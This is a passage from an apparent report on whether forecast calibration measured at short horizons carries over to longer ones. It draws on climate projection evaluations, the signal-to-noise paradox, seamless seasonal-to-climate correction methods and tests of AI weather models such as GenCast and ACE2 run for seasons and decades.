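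Researchers tested a British and a Canadian system this way, using hindcasts that began every five years between about 1960 and 2005. Both systems predicted the average temperature of years two to nine better than climatology did over much of the world, mainly because they captured the warming trend. Starting from the observed state of the ocean added little. It seemed to help the British system in the North Atlantic and the Canadian one in the tropical Atlantic, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Neither system predicted rainfall significantly better than climatology anywhere.

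Even the temperature result shows less skill than it seems to, because a warming trend makes the long-run average easy to beat. The ensembles' spread was also a poor guide to uncertainty. Both systems gave better probabilities when the researchers used the typical size of past errors instead. All of these results are rough because they come from only about ten starting dates.

A newer method confirms that the source of skill changes with the horizon. *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* (Fernandez and Barnes, 2025) searches more than 100,000 simulated years from 29 climate models for those that most resemble the present, then bases its forecast on what happened next in those simulations. A neural network learns which parts of the globe should match most closely for each region and lead time.

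In nearly all tests, which went up to ten years ahead, the neural network's forecasts were more accurate than using the average of the previous 30 years. They were about as accurate as those from physics-based models that started from observations. When forecasting one year ahead for the Amazon, southern India and the African Great Lakes, the network gave some weight to the El Niño region, but it no longer did so when forecasting two years ahead. At longer lead times, it relied more on places that seem to reflect the long-term warming trend.

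### Projections of global warming

Over several decades, greenhouse gases affect global temperature more than the ocean's starting state does. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool.

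A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because its authors assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming with forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. They calculated

$$\text{implied warming from doubled CO}_2 = 3.7 \times \frac{\text{change in temperature}}{\text{change in forcing}}$$

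where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Their middle scenario, which they thought the most plausible, predicted about 54% too much warming. But it also had forcing growing 27% too fast, mostly because it overestimated methane and industrial gases. After correcting for that error (1.54 / 1.27), the model's warming for a given amount of forcing was roughly 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

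The table gives each projection's skill relative to a forecast of no change, and a skill score of 1 is perfect. The last projection comes from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
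| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mitchell's projection shows that a forecast can also be right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s projected too much warming for a given forcing because they left out the time the ocean takes to absorb heat. They also included only carbon dioxide's influence, which made the forcing too small, so the two errors roughly cancelled. Someone who checked only the temperatures would have ranked Mitchell's model above Hansen's.

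The correction for forcing is a simple ratio, which doesn't work when a scenario's forcing differs greatly from actual forcing. All three Hansen scenarios come from the same model, but the low-emissions one, whose forcing stops growing after 2000, scores far worse than the others after the correction.

A forecast of no change is easy to beat once warming is under way. It was more credible in 1970, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted the wrong direction. The early modellers did better because they had a physical theory of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* later extended the temperature comparison to 2020.

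This is good evidence of skill over horizons of 16 to 40 years, but it covers only temperature and only one climate history. The projections overlap in time, so they are far from 17 independent successes. The scores are also based on temperature trends rather than probabilities, so they don't measure calibration.

Measured forecast success doesn't fall steadily as the horizon lengthens, although the measures at different horizons aren't directly comparable because the quantities and the reference forecasts differ.

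| Forecast | Horizon | Main source of skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on one day in Queens | 7 days | State of the atmosphere | About 6% better than the base rate |
| Temperature of a season, by region | 2 to 4 months | Ocean, especially El Niño | Most common calibration grade is 4 out of 5 |
| Average rainfall, by region | Years 2 to 9 | Little found | Not significantly better than the base rate |
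| Average temperature, by region | Years 2 to 9 | Warming trend | Better than the base rate over much of the world |
| Global temperature trend | 16 to 40 years | Greenhouse gases | Average skill of 0.69 relative to no change |

### The signal-to-noise paradox

Raw weather ensembles are often overconfident. Some seasonal and decadal ensembles seem to have the opposite fault, mainly over the North Atlantic. Their average forecast matches the real world better than it matches the ensemble's own members, as if the real climate were more predictable than the model's. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, describe the usual measure, the ratio of predictable components:

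$$\text{RPC} = \frac{\text{correlation of the ensemble average with the real outcome}}{\text{correlation of the ensemble average with a single member}}$$

If the real outcome behaved like one more member, the ratio would be 1. A ratio clearly above 1 is the paradox.

Suppose a large ensemble's average correlates at 0.6 with real winters but only at 0.3 with the ensemble's own members, so the ratio is 2. Suppose also that this year's average is 0.3 standard deviations of winter weather above normal. Taken literally, the ensemble gives a 62% chance of an above-normal winter. Past winters show that the forecast should be twice as far from normal, with a narrower spread, which raises the chance to 77%.

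A correction learned from overconfident short-range forecasts would make this underconfidence worse. For example, a Platt parameter of $a = 0.7$ would lower the 62% to 59%, but at this horizon $a$ should be about 2.4.

Short-range forecasts may also fail to reveal the problem. *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models* finds no paradox in the first two weeks of a forecast, but finds it at longer ranges, up to a couple of months. Weisheimer and colleagues are less sure. They describe preliminary results in which a weak problem appeared at about 30 days and disappeared at longer lead times.

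One group of explanations is that models respond too weakly to real influences on the weather. Storms over the Atlantic help maintain the larger wind patterns that steer them, and this feedback is too weak in almost all current models. *Missing eddy feedback may explain weak signal to noise ratios in climate predictions* reports that forecasting systems with more realistic feedback have more skill and a smaller signal-to-noise error. That supports the explanation, although the better systems may differ in other ways. Models also transmit the influence of the tropics too weakly. In one experiment, strengthening the link between tropical winds high in the atmosphere and the North Atlantic removed the signal-to-noise error.

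Another explanation is that the real atmosphere settles into a few persistent patterns, while simulated atmospheres leave them too easily. The models could then have about the right signal but too much noise. Finer model grids might fix both kinds of fault, but running them for whole seasons and decades takes a lot of computing power.

Other scientists suspect that part of the paradox is statistical. Bröcker, Charlton-Perez and Weisheimer (2023), in *A statistical perspective on the signal–to–noise paradox*, analysed how the ratio depends on a few simple variances. When the model's signal is small, a slight change in those variances can change the ratio a lot. Some of the first evidence came from only 20 winters. With 20 winters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so it includes the 0.3 in the example above. With 110 winters, it would narrow to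 about 0.47 to 0.71.

Longer records weaken the evidence for the signal-to-noise paradox. Weisheimer and colleagues report that in hindcasts covering 110 years, parts of the North Atlantic showed it late in the twentieth century but not in the early or middle decades. A few extreme winters also account for most of the effect. Short sets of seasonal hindcasts can make an ensemble look underconfident even when 40 years of hindcasts mostly show overconfidence, especially in the tropics.

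*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) offers a test that also works for yes/no forecasts. It compares the score implied by a forecaster's probabilities with the score the same forecasts would get after perfect recalibration, each relative to its own base rate. A forecast of $p$ implies a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. In this invented example, each forecaster splits the questions into two equal groups, and half of all the events happen.

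| Forecaster | Says | Events happen | Score implied | Score after recalibration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 40% and 60% | 20% and 80% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Overconfident | 10% and 90% | 30% and 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

On artificial data, Bröcker and Bach's measures identified the same forecasts as having the problem as the older ratio did. But they gave mixed results on real forecasts of North Atlantic winters, which earlier work had treated as a clear case of the problem.

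So it is too early to assume that long-range climate ensembles are generally underconfident. But the direction of miscalibration can change with the horizon, and we can't tell whether it has changed from a correction fitted at one to two weeks.

### Trends and events in society

Questions about society also differ in what makes them predictable. Most of the people who will be 70 in Japan in 2040 already live there, so a demographer can forecast their number fairly well. Nobody can predict as confidently who will be prime minister that year. The two kinds of question therefore need separate calibration figures, even at the same horizon.

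Mistakes about trends, like mistakes about yearly rates, barely affect scores on questions that resolve quickly. In the warming example, a forecaster who didn't know about the trend would say 50% at every horizon, which adds only 0.003 to the Brier score at one year but 0.18 at ten years.

Forecasters could separate inputs from responses, as Hausfather and colleagues did. A question writer who asks how much electricity data centres will use in 2035 could also ask how many chips they will contain and how much power each chip will need. A forecaster who puts the number of chips 50% too high and the power per chip a third too low gets the total right, as Mitchell did with temperature. Asking about each separately would expose both errors, and some of the answers would come in well before 2035.

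Trends in society are harder to extend than the warming trend, because no physical law connects the inputs to the outcome and people can change course. Averaging also helps less, since one war or financial crisis can affect every country in the average. Lorenz warned of a similar problem in climate models, where a relationship that fits today's measurements may fail in an ice age. Todd's forecasts of AI progress went wrong similarly when he gave too much weight to a trend from before progress sped up.

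Forecasts of single events need their own track record. A trend can change how often wars or financial crises happen over a decade, but forecasters may still be unable to predict the year of the next one. For such events, the useful long-range forecast is often a rate, and scoring it requires many comparable cases.

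## Can calibration measured on seasonal forecasts correct climate projections?

Southern England had two dry winters in a row between 2004 and 2006, which raised the question of whether Britain needed a national water grid. *Reliability of precipitation* (Doblas-Reyes, Palmer and colleagues, 2007) uses this decision as an example of a general problem. Climate models broadly agreed that wet winters would become more common in northern Europe, but nobody could check their probabilities for decades. The paper proposes checking seasonal forecasts, which takes only months, and using the results to correct the long-range probabilities. Climate scientists have partly tested this approach, which is much like using an AI system's record on quickly resolving questions to correct its forecasts for 2050.

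### The 2008 proposal

*Toward seamless prediction* (Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, 2008) used calibration measured on seasonal hindcasts to correct rainfall projections from the IPCC's fourth assessment report. The hindcasts came from DEMETER, a set produced by several European models. The projections came from a different collection of models, and the argument would be stronger if the same model had produced both.

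The method is meant to catch errors that all the models share. Palmer's *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate* gives the example of blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays in place and keeps rain away. If every model simulates blocking badly, they can all agree on a projection that is wrong. The spread between the models won't reveal the problem, but comparing their seasonal forecasts with observations might.

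Rodwell, in *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, recalls that the 2008 paper compared a climate model to a chain, only as good as its weakest link. The first link is fast processes such as cloud formation, the next is the spread of disturbances around the globe, and the last is the slower responses of oceans, ice and living things. Seasonal forecasts test the early links, so Palmer and colleagues held that good seasonal calibration is necessary for trustworthy projections but not sufficient. A model with good seasonal calibration could still be wrong about melting ice, or about how much carbon warmer soils release.

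Scaife, Buontempo and colleagues (2009) published a comment on the proposal in the same journal, and Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2009) wrote a reply.

### How the correction works

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability, so perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Weisheimer and Palmer graded seasonal forecasts by the slope $b$ of a straight line fitted to the plotted points. A full correction replaces each projected probability $p$ with the frequency that such a line gives for $p$, which is $\tfrac{1}{3} + b(p - \tfrac{1}{3})$.

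If a model projects that 70% of summers late this century will be dry by past standards, and the slope for its seasonal forecasts of dry summers is 0.2, the corrected probability is 41%. Dry summers would become slightly more common instead of twice as common, and a reservoir that pays for itself only if at least half of summers are dry would no longer be worth building. Palmer discounts strong projected probabilities of dry winters in northern Europe because the seasonal forecasts were poorly calibrated.

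A later version of the correction rotates the fitted line only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from its original angle to the diagonal. The table shows this correction applied to the 70% projection.

| $\varepsilon$ | Slope after the correction | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.20 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 47% |
| 1 (full correction) | 1 | 41% |

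### Reasons to doubt it

The formula moves every projection toward one third, the past frequency of dry seasons. This makes sense for seasonal forecasts, because a third of the seasons in the record were dry by definition. In a changed climate, however, the long-run frequency is what the projection is meant to estimate. With a slope of 0.2, the formula lowers even a projection that every summer will be dry to 47%, so a corrected projection could never show that most summers will be dry.

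The fitted line must also correct probabilities that seasonal forecasts seldom reach. Palmer and Weisheimer (2012) note in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Forecasts* that ECMWF's forecast probabilities of a wet summer in South Asia mostly stayed near one third and very rarely exceeded 50%. Correcting a projection of 70% or 90% would therefore depend almost entirely on assuming that the line stays straight at higher probabilities.

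Good seasonal calibration may not be necessary for every kind of climate projection. Some of the models that projected global warming well in the 1970s were far too simple to forecast a season's rain in any region. It is more plausible that good seasonal calibration is necessary for projecting regional rainfall, which depends on winds and storms on both seasonal and climate timescales. Good seasonal calibration alone is also weak evidence that a system's climate projections are good. A system that always gave the base rate in its seasonal forecasts would be well calibrated, so the method would leave its climate projections unchanged, however bad they were.

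Calibration can also change a great deal within a few months. Palmer and Weisheimer graded the forecasts that ECMWF started on 1 May. For central North America, forecasts of a wet May got a 5, the best grade, but forecasts of a wet June to August got a 1. For dry weather in southern Europe, the grade fell from 4 to 2. They attribute the North American drop to the fading influence of the atmosphere's starting state after the first month, which leaves the forecast dependent on processes that the model represents less well. A correction based on the May forecasts would have been wrong for June to August.

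Palmer and Weisheimer themselves warn against relying on after-the-fact calibration, because it can leave forecasts hardly different from the base rate.

### Testing against a stand-in truth

Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, tested the method without waiting for the end of the century. They let a detailed climate model stand in for reality and used a coarser version of the same model as the forecaster. The detailed version divided the atmosphere into cells about 20 km wide, and the coarse one used cells about 180 km wide. The test had four steps:

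1. Run the coarse model as a seasonal forecaster for 1979–2003, with 21 ensemble members starting around 1 May and 21 around 1 November each year.
2. Compare its forecasts of wet and dry seasons with the detailed model's seasons, and fit a reliability line for each of 21 land regions.
3. Run both models for 2075–99 with the same assumed emissions.
4. Correct the coarse model's probabilities for 2075–99 and compare them with the frequencies in the detailed model.

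The stand-in has to be a plausible world that differs from the forecaster's, but it doesn't have to match the real climate exactly. The detailed model's rainfall was slightly closer to observations. Climate scientists use this approach for other methods too. For example, *Assessment of ensemble selection methods aligning decadal climate variability* (Cos, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare ways of choosing ensemble members.

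The correction helped most with dry Mediterranean summers. The coarse model projected strong summer drying over much of Europe, while the detailed model showed only weak changes. The full correction cut the typical error in the Mediterranean probabilities by 34%, for example from 30 percentage points to about 20. The best value of $\varepsilon$ varied by region and season.

| Region and season | Best $\varepsilon$ |
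|---|---|
| Mediterranean, dry summers, wet summers and dry winters | 1.0 |
| Mediterranean, wet winters | 0.9 |
| Most regions in summer | Above 0.5 |
| Most regions in winter | Lower than in summer |
| Eastern North America and the Amazon in winter | 0 |

### What the test can show

Matsueda and colleagues chose each region's $\varepsilon$ to bring the corrected probabilities as close as possible to the stand-in's future. They also allowed $\varepsilon = 0$, which means no correction, so the chosen correction could never increase the error. The drop in errors across many regions is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

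Some improvement was likely even if the seasonal forecasts contained no useful information. Let $d_i$ be the change in frequency that the coarse model projects at place $i$, and $t_i$ the change in the detailed model. If the correction multiplies every projected change in a region by the same number, the best number is

$$m = \frac{\sum_i d_i t_i}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

Suppose the coarse model is right on average, but its projections contain random errors as large as the true changes. Then $m$ is about 0.5, and halving every projected change cuts the typical error by 29%. Any seasonal slope between 0 and 0.5, even one picked at random, would allow a correction of this size. Weather forecasts became more accurate for the same reason when forecasters moved them toward the average.

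The strength of the best correction is more informative. Squared error rises equally on both sides of the best multiplier, so for slopes between 0 and 1, a best $\varepsilon$ above 0.5 means that the full correction would also have beaten no correction. The full correction would therefore have helped in most regions in summer, which the test's design did not guarantee. A forecaster could have applied it without seeing the future, because it uses only the seasonal hindcasts. The winter results are less encouraging.

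But this doesn't show that the seasonal forecasts identified which regions needed correcting. Matsueda and colleagues found no apparent connection between a region's seasonal grade and how much the correction reduced its error. If poor seasonal calibration were a good guide to poor projections, regions with low grades should generally have improved more, although a region with little projected change had little room to improve. The two winter cases with $\varepsilon = 0$ fit the proposal but support it only weakly, because they already had grades of 5 and 4, so even a full correction would have changed little.

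A stricter test would apply the full correction everywhere and compare it with reducing every region's projected change by the same percentage. If the regional corrections did better, that would show that seasonal forecasts can be used to identify where to distrust the model. The 2016 results can't establish this.

The test also left out most of the slow processes. Both models were given sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs, and the hindcasts used observed values, which a real seasonal forecaster wouldn't have. The results therefore apply to fast atmospheric processes such as clouds and convection (the rising of warm air in storms), but not to errors in predicting the ocean. And because the forecaster and the stand-in were versions of one model, the test could not detect faults they shared, which the proposal was meant to catch.

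Chance also limits the test, because the detailed model ran only once for each period. If the true frequency of dry summers at some place is 33%, the frequency counted over 25 independent summers could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. No correction can remove that part of the error. Matsueda and colleagues expect better results if the hindcasts start from the detailed model's atmosphere instead of the real one, particularly in winter, when the starting state matters more.

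### Six-hour forecasts as a test of climate models

A much shorter forecast can show whether a climate model's fast processes are realistic. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, use the routine by which weather services estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Every six hours, the service combines the latest short forecast with new observations, which shifts the forecast up or down. Random errors mostly cancel over many cycles, leaving

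$$\text{average correction from observations} \approx -\,\text{average drift of the model in six hours}$$

Suppose a model cools the air over the Amazon by 0.3°C too much every six hours, and its random errors have a standard deviation of 1°C. This drift would be very hard to detect in a single forecast. But January contains 124 six-hour cycles, and if their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the average error is only 0.09°C, so the drift would be clear after a month.

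Rodwell and Palmer applied this to results from climateprediction.net, a project that had run thousands of versions of a British climate model on home computers, with different settings for uncertain processes. Doubling carbon dioxide produced warming of about 2 to 12°C, depending on the version. All the versions that warmed by more than 6°C used the same setting, which cut the mixing between rising storm air and its surroundings to a fifth of its normal rate.

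When Rodwell and Palmer made this change in ECMWF's weather model, convection heated the air over the Amazon far too strongly within hours, and the other processes didn't balance the heating. They argued that if the British model behaved the same way, the highest warming estimate could be halved. This is a substantial assumption because the two models are different.

The altered model still passed a conventional test of how well it simulated today's climate. Errors in different processes can cancel over years, as they did in Mitchell's 1970 projection. They have little time to interact in the first few hours, so it is easier to find the process at fault. The six-hour test also typically took only about 5% as much computing as a 100-year simulation.

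Sherwood et al. (2020) later estimated a 66% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2.6 and 3.9°C of warming, and found that the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C comes from past climates. This supports Rodwell and Palmer's doubts about the highest estimates, but it doesn't validate the six-hour test.

The test covers only processes fast enough to affect a weather forecast. About 80% of the uncertain settings in one earlier study of the British model controlled such processes, but a model could pass the test and still simulate the ocean poorly. Failing the test is a reason to put less weight on a particular model, whereas the seasonal correction reduces a projected probability without identifying what is wrong.

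### Using seasonal forecasts to choose longer ones

*Constraining decadal climate predictions with seasonal forecasts* (Solaraju-Murali, Torralba and colleagues, 2025) uses a new seasonal forecast to select among predictions for the following years. It keeps the members of a decadal ensemble that best match the sea temperatures in the seasonal forecast. If that forecast shows an El Niño, for example, the method favours members in which one is developing.

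Delgado-Torres, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Seamless climate information from months to multiple years*, tried 320 ways of making this selection. Each method kept the best 30 from a pool of 197 decadal runs and 264 longer climate projections. They counted how many months in a row forecasts issued in May had significant skill at predicting sea temperature in the El Niño region.

| Forecast | Months of significant skill |
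|---|---|
| Projections that ignore the current ocean state | 0 |
| Decadal predictions, without selection | 13 |
| Best of the 320 selection methods | 21 |
| Forecasts run specifically for the next two years | 22 |

The best of 320 methods will look a little better than it is, because Delgado-Torres and colleagues ranked the methods on the same years they used to measure skill. But the benefit is unlikely to be just luck, because several similar methods reached 20 months and all of the top 20 used seasonal forecasts instead of recent observations. None beat the forecasts run specifically for the purpose, but those need a lot of computing, while forecasting centres can repeat the selection every month with very little.

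The selection also avoids sudden jumps between forecasts for different horizons. In May 1997, the seasonal forecast correctly predicted a very strong El Niño, with the sea 2.9°C warmer than normal six months later. The decadal predictions, which had started in late 1996, showed only 1.2°C. Switching from the seasonal forecast to the decadal predictions after six months would have abruptly lowered the expected warming by 1.7°C. The selected members predicted the strong El Niño and continued smoothly into the next year.

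The benefit fades quickly. For air temperature, one of the best selection methods significantly outperformed the unselected decadal predictions over 30% of the globe in the first year, but over only 12% in the second. Such a drop would be expected if most of the extra information is about the current El Niño. The benefit may last longer where the ocean changes more slowly. In *Constraining projections using decadal predictions*, Befort, O'Reilly and Weisheimer (2020) selected climate projections that agreed with decadal predictions, and found that the improvement in part of the North Atlantic lasted beyond the ten years those predictions covered.

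These studies are evidence that skill can carry over to longer horizons, but they don't show that calibration does. Delgado-Torres and colleagues measured the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and that correlation would be the same if every predicted departure from normal were doubled.

### When should a short-horizon correction carry over?

A correction fitted at a short horizon should work at a longer one when the same processes cause the errors at both. Errors in simulating storms affect a forecast within hours and still affect rainfall projections for 2090, so short forecasts can help correct those projections. An error in how quickly the deep ocean takes up heat hardly affects next season's rain, so a record of seasonal rainfall forecasts won't reveal it.

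AI forecasters also make both errors that are the same at every horizon and errors that grow with it. If a language model hedges by the same amount whatever the deadline, a Platt correction fitted on one-month questions should help with five-year ones. The correction won't fix a misjudged rate of technological progress, because that mistake barely affects one-month forecasts.

Developers can get some evidence of which error they face by fitting the correction separately at each horizon where they have outcomes. If the correction stays the same from one week to one year on comparable questions, a common cause is more likely, though a slower error could still appear later. If it changes steadily, the one-week correction is unsuitable for five years. Kalshi's weather prices fail this check because they need opposite corrections in the last hour and a month ahead.

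The Freeciv experiment would allow a fairer version of the 2016 climate test because the simulated games provide outcomes at all seven horizons. Researchers could fit a correction to forecasts 30 turns ahead in some games, then apply it unchanged to forecasts 210 turns ahead in others. They could compare this with moving every forecast toward the base rate by a fixed percentage, chosen without looking at the long-horizon outcomes. This test could show that the correction fails, which Matsueda and colleagues' procedure could not.

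## Do AI weather models trained on short forecasts work at longer horizons?

AI weather models offer a direct test of transfer. They are trained to forecast a few hours or a day ahead, and researchers can then run them for months or decades and compare the results with the historical record. Many of these runs stay stable and produce realistic averages, but calibration is harder. In the most detailed seasonal test, the model's temperature probabilities were good only when researchers gave it the sea temperatures that later occurred.

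### How a short forecast becomes a long one

An AI weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere, such as the temperature, wind and pressure at each point on a global grid, and predicts the state one step later. It learns this step from decades of past weather. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the prediction back in as the new starting state and repeats the step. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write this as

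$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \ldots)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $f$ is the change that the neural network predicts. (Some models predict the next state itself instead of the change.) Long forecasts need many steps.

| Model | Step | Length of run | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 | 6 hours | 4 weeks | 112 |
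| GenCast | 12 hours | 4 months | about 240 |
| ArchesWeather | 1 day | 45 years | about 16,500 |

Small errors can build up over these steps. Suppose each six-hour step adds 0.01°C of excess warmth. If nothing counteracts the error, the forecast is 1.1°C too warm after four weeks. If the simulated atmosphere also loses 2% of any excess warmth at each step, the error levels off at 0.5°C, and the run can continue indefinitely with a slightly warm climate. If each step enlarges existing errors, the run becomes unstable and ends in impossible values.

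Long forecasts can also become blurred. Many models learn by minimizing squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has an expected squared error of 400, added up over both towns. A forecast of 10 mm for each has an error of only 200, even though that outcome won't happen. GenCast, a model from Google DeepMind, avoids much of this blurring by drawing one possible outcome at random at each step. Repeating the whole forecast with different random draws gives an ensemble.

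Errors about slow processes are harder to notice because they barely affect the training score. Suppose 99% of any departure from normal sea temperature remains the next day, but a model learns 98%. If random changes keep the sea's overall variability constant, the model's squared error one day ahead is only 0.5% larger than the minimum possible. After 90 days, 40% of the original departure remains, but the model predicts 16%.

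A long run can therefore "work" in several senses. It is stable if its values stay physically possible, and its averages are realistic if the simulated climate resembles the real one. Skill and calibration concern forecasts of particular outcomes, such as whether next winter will be unusually warm. A program that replayed randomly chosen past winters would be stable and have realistic averages and calibrated probabilities, but it would have no skill.

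### Three to four weeks ahead

de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, ran GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 for four weeks, well beyond the range their developers designed them for. One set of 456 forecasts covered 1981 to 2018, which overlaps with the models' training data. Another set of 60 forecasts, from January 2022 to June 2024, did not overlap. The researchers compared both sets with physics-based ensembles of nine members.

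In the larger set, the AI models were slightly more accurate than the physics-based system in the first week. By weeks three and four, they were about as accurate as a single member of that system's ensemble but less accurate than the average of all nine members. The comparison with a single member is fairer because averaging removes much of the random error in single runs. Neither AI model produced an ensemble, so the study couldn't test calibration.

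In the third week, the AI models had less skill over the tropical oceans than the physics-based systems, which simulate the water below the surface. After two weeks, GraphCast also made the Madden–Julian Oscillation too strong and moved it too slowly. This band of storms moves east around the tropics and typically returns every 30 to 60 days. In week three, GraphCast still got the oscillation's rainfall pattern about right, but the amounts were too extreme.

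For the larger set, de Burgh-Day and colleagues removed drift by subtracting each model's average forecast at each lead time. The newer set covered too few years for this, and GraphCast forecast the oscillation much worse on it. Uncorrected drift probably explains some of the difference, since GraphCast had large wind errors in the region. GraphCast was also trained on the earlier years, which may have helped it on the larger set. If drift is the main reason, GraphCast's good results at three weeks depended on a correction that required three-week forecasts and their outcomes.

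### A season ahead

Chris Kent and colleagues at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, tested a different model, ACE2, over the 23 winters from 1993/94 to 2015/16. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2025, *ACE2*) designed the model to respond to changes in sea temperature and greenhouse gases. It runs in six-hour steps. It doesn't simulate the ocean, so Kent and colleagues had to supply the sea temperatures. They assumed that the sea temperature's departure from normal at the start of each forecast would last all season.

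The Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability* reports that ACE2's skill was comparable to that of physics-based models, though generally lower. Its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters, had a correlation of just under 0.5 with the outcomes. Physics-based models typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. With only 23 winters, the 95% confidence interval for ACE2 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so this doesn't show which is better. ACE2 did poorly on the exceptionally cold winter of 2009/10, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty with conditions outside its training data. It needed only about a thousandth of the computing, according to Ai2's *New applications of ACE2*. (Ai2 is the research institute that developed the model.)

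GenCast is a harder test of transfer because its developers built it only for forecasts of up to about two weeks. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026) ran it with 20 ensemble members from 1 November to the end of February for each of about 30 winters. In one version, they held the sea temperature's departure from normal constant, as Kent and colleagues had done. In the other, they supplied the sea temperatures that actually occurred. A real forecaster couldn't do this, but comparing the two versions shows how much of the error comes from not knowing future sea temperatures.

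The table gives the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes for December to February, after removing the warming trend. SEAS5 is ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system.

| | GenCast, constant sea anomaly | GenCast, actual sea temperatures | SEAS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Temperature, northern mid and high latitudes | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Pressure, tropics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
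| Pressure, northern mid and high latitudes | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rain and snow, tropics | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rain and snow, northern mid and high latitudes | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

With a constant sea anomaly, GenCast nearly matched SEAS5 in the northern mid and high latitudes. It did worse in the tropics and, for temperature, in the southern mid and high latitudes (0.49 against 0.63). It also produced much of the right rainfall pattern in a strong El Niño winter and in a strong winter of La Niña, El Niño's cold counterpart. Sea temperatures hardly affect a 12-hour forecast, so these results are good evidence that a model can learn a slow influence from short steps. GenCast's runs drifted no more than SEAS5's.

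GenCast's calibration was worse. Antonio and colleagues checked its probabilities that a winter would be in the warmest or coldest third. When the sea temperature anomaly was held constant, the results were close to the no-skill line, where forecasts score no better than the base rate. On that line, events given an 80% chance happen about 57% of the time. With the actual sea temperatures, GenCast's temperature probabilities were about as well calibrated as SEAS5's. Its pressure probabilities improved only a little, and both systems stayed close to the no-skill line for rain and snow.

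The lack of a simulated ocean probably explains much of the overconfidence about temperature. All 20 members used the same assumed sea temperatures, so their spread did not reflect possible changes in the sea. GenCast could therefore represent uncertainty in the atmosphere correctly and still give overconfident seasonal forecasts.

Even 30 winters leave a lot of uncertainty. A 2025 preprint of the GenCast study covered about 20 winters. In it, the version of GenCast with a constant sea anomaly had a correlation of 0.37 for the North Atlantic Oscillation, and the version with actual sea temperatures seemed better calibrated than SEAS5. With ten more winters, the correlation fell to 0.27, which is not significantly above zero, and the calibration advantage disappeared. SEAS5 had a correlation of 0.20 with the same number of ensemble members as GenCast, but 0.43 in other work with all 51 of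 its members, so the study doesn't establish which system has the higher correlation.

### Forty-five years

ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen were originally built to forecast ten days ahead. ArchesWeather makes a single prediction, and ArchesWeatherGen adds random variation to recover the detail that averaging removes. In *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026) had to retrain both models to simulate 1978 to 2024. The new versions predict daily averages and take each month's observed sea temperature and sea ice as inputs. These changes follow *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a shared protocol for comparing AI climate models.

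Although the models were trained only to predict one day ahead, they remained stable for the whole run and reproduced the yearly cycle. Their temperatures about 1.5 km up were on average within 0.05°C of the observed climate from 1979 to 2014, while one leading physics-based model was off by 0.24°C. The AI models had an advantage because their training data covered nearly all of those years. Their errors in average climate were similar in 2015–2024, which was not in the training data, but they missed some of the faster warming in those years.

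ArchesWeather lost fine detail, as expected from training on squared error, and its extreme winds were too weak. ArchesWeatherGen kept the detail and came closer to the observed extremes.

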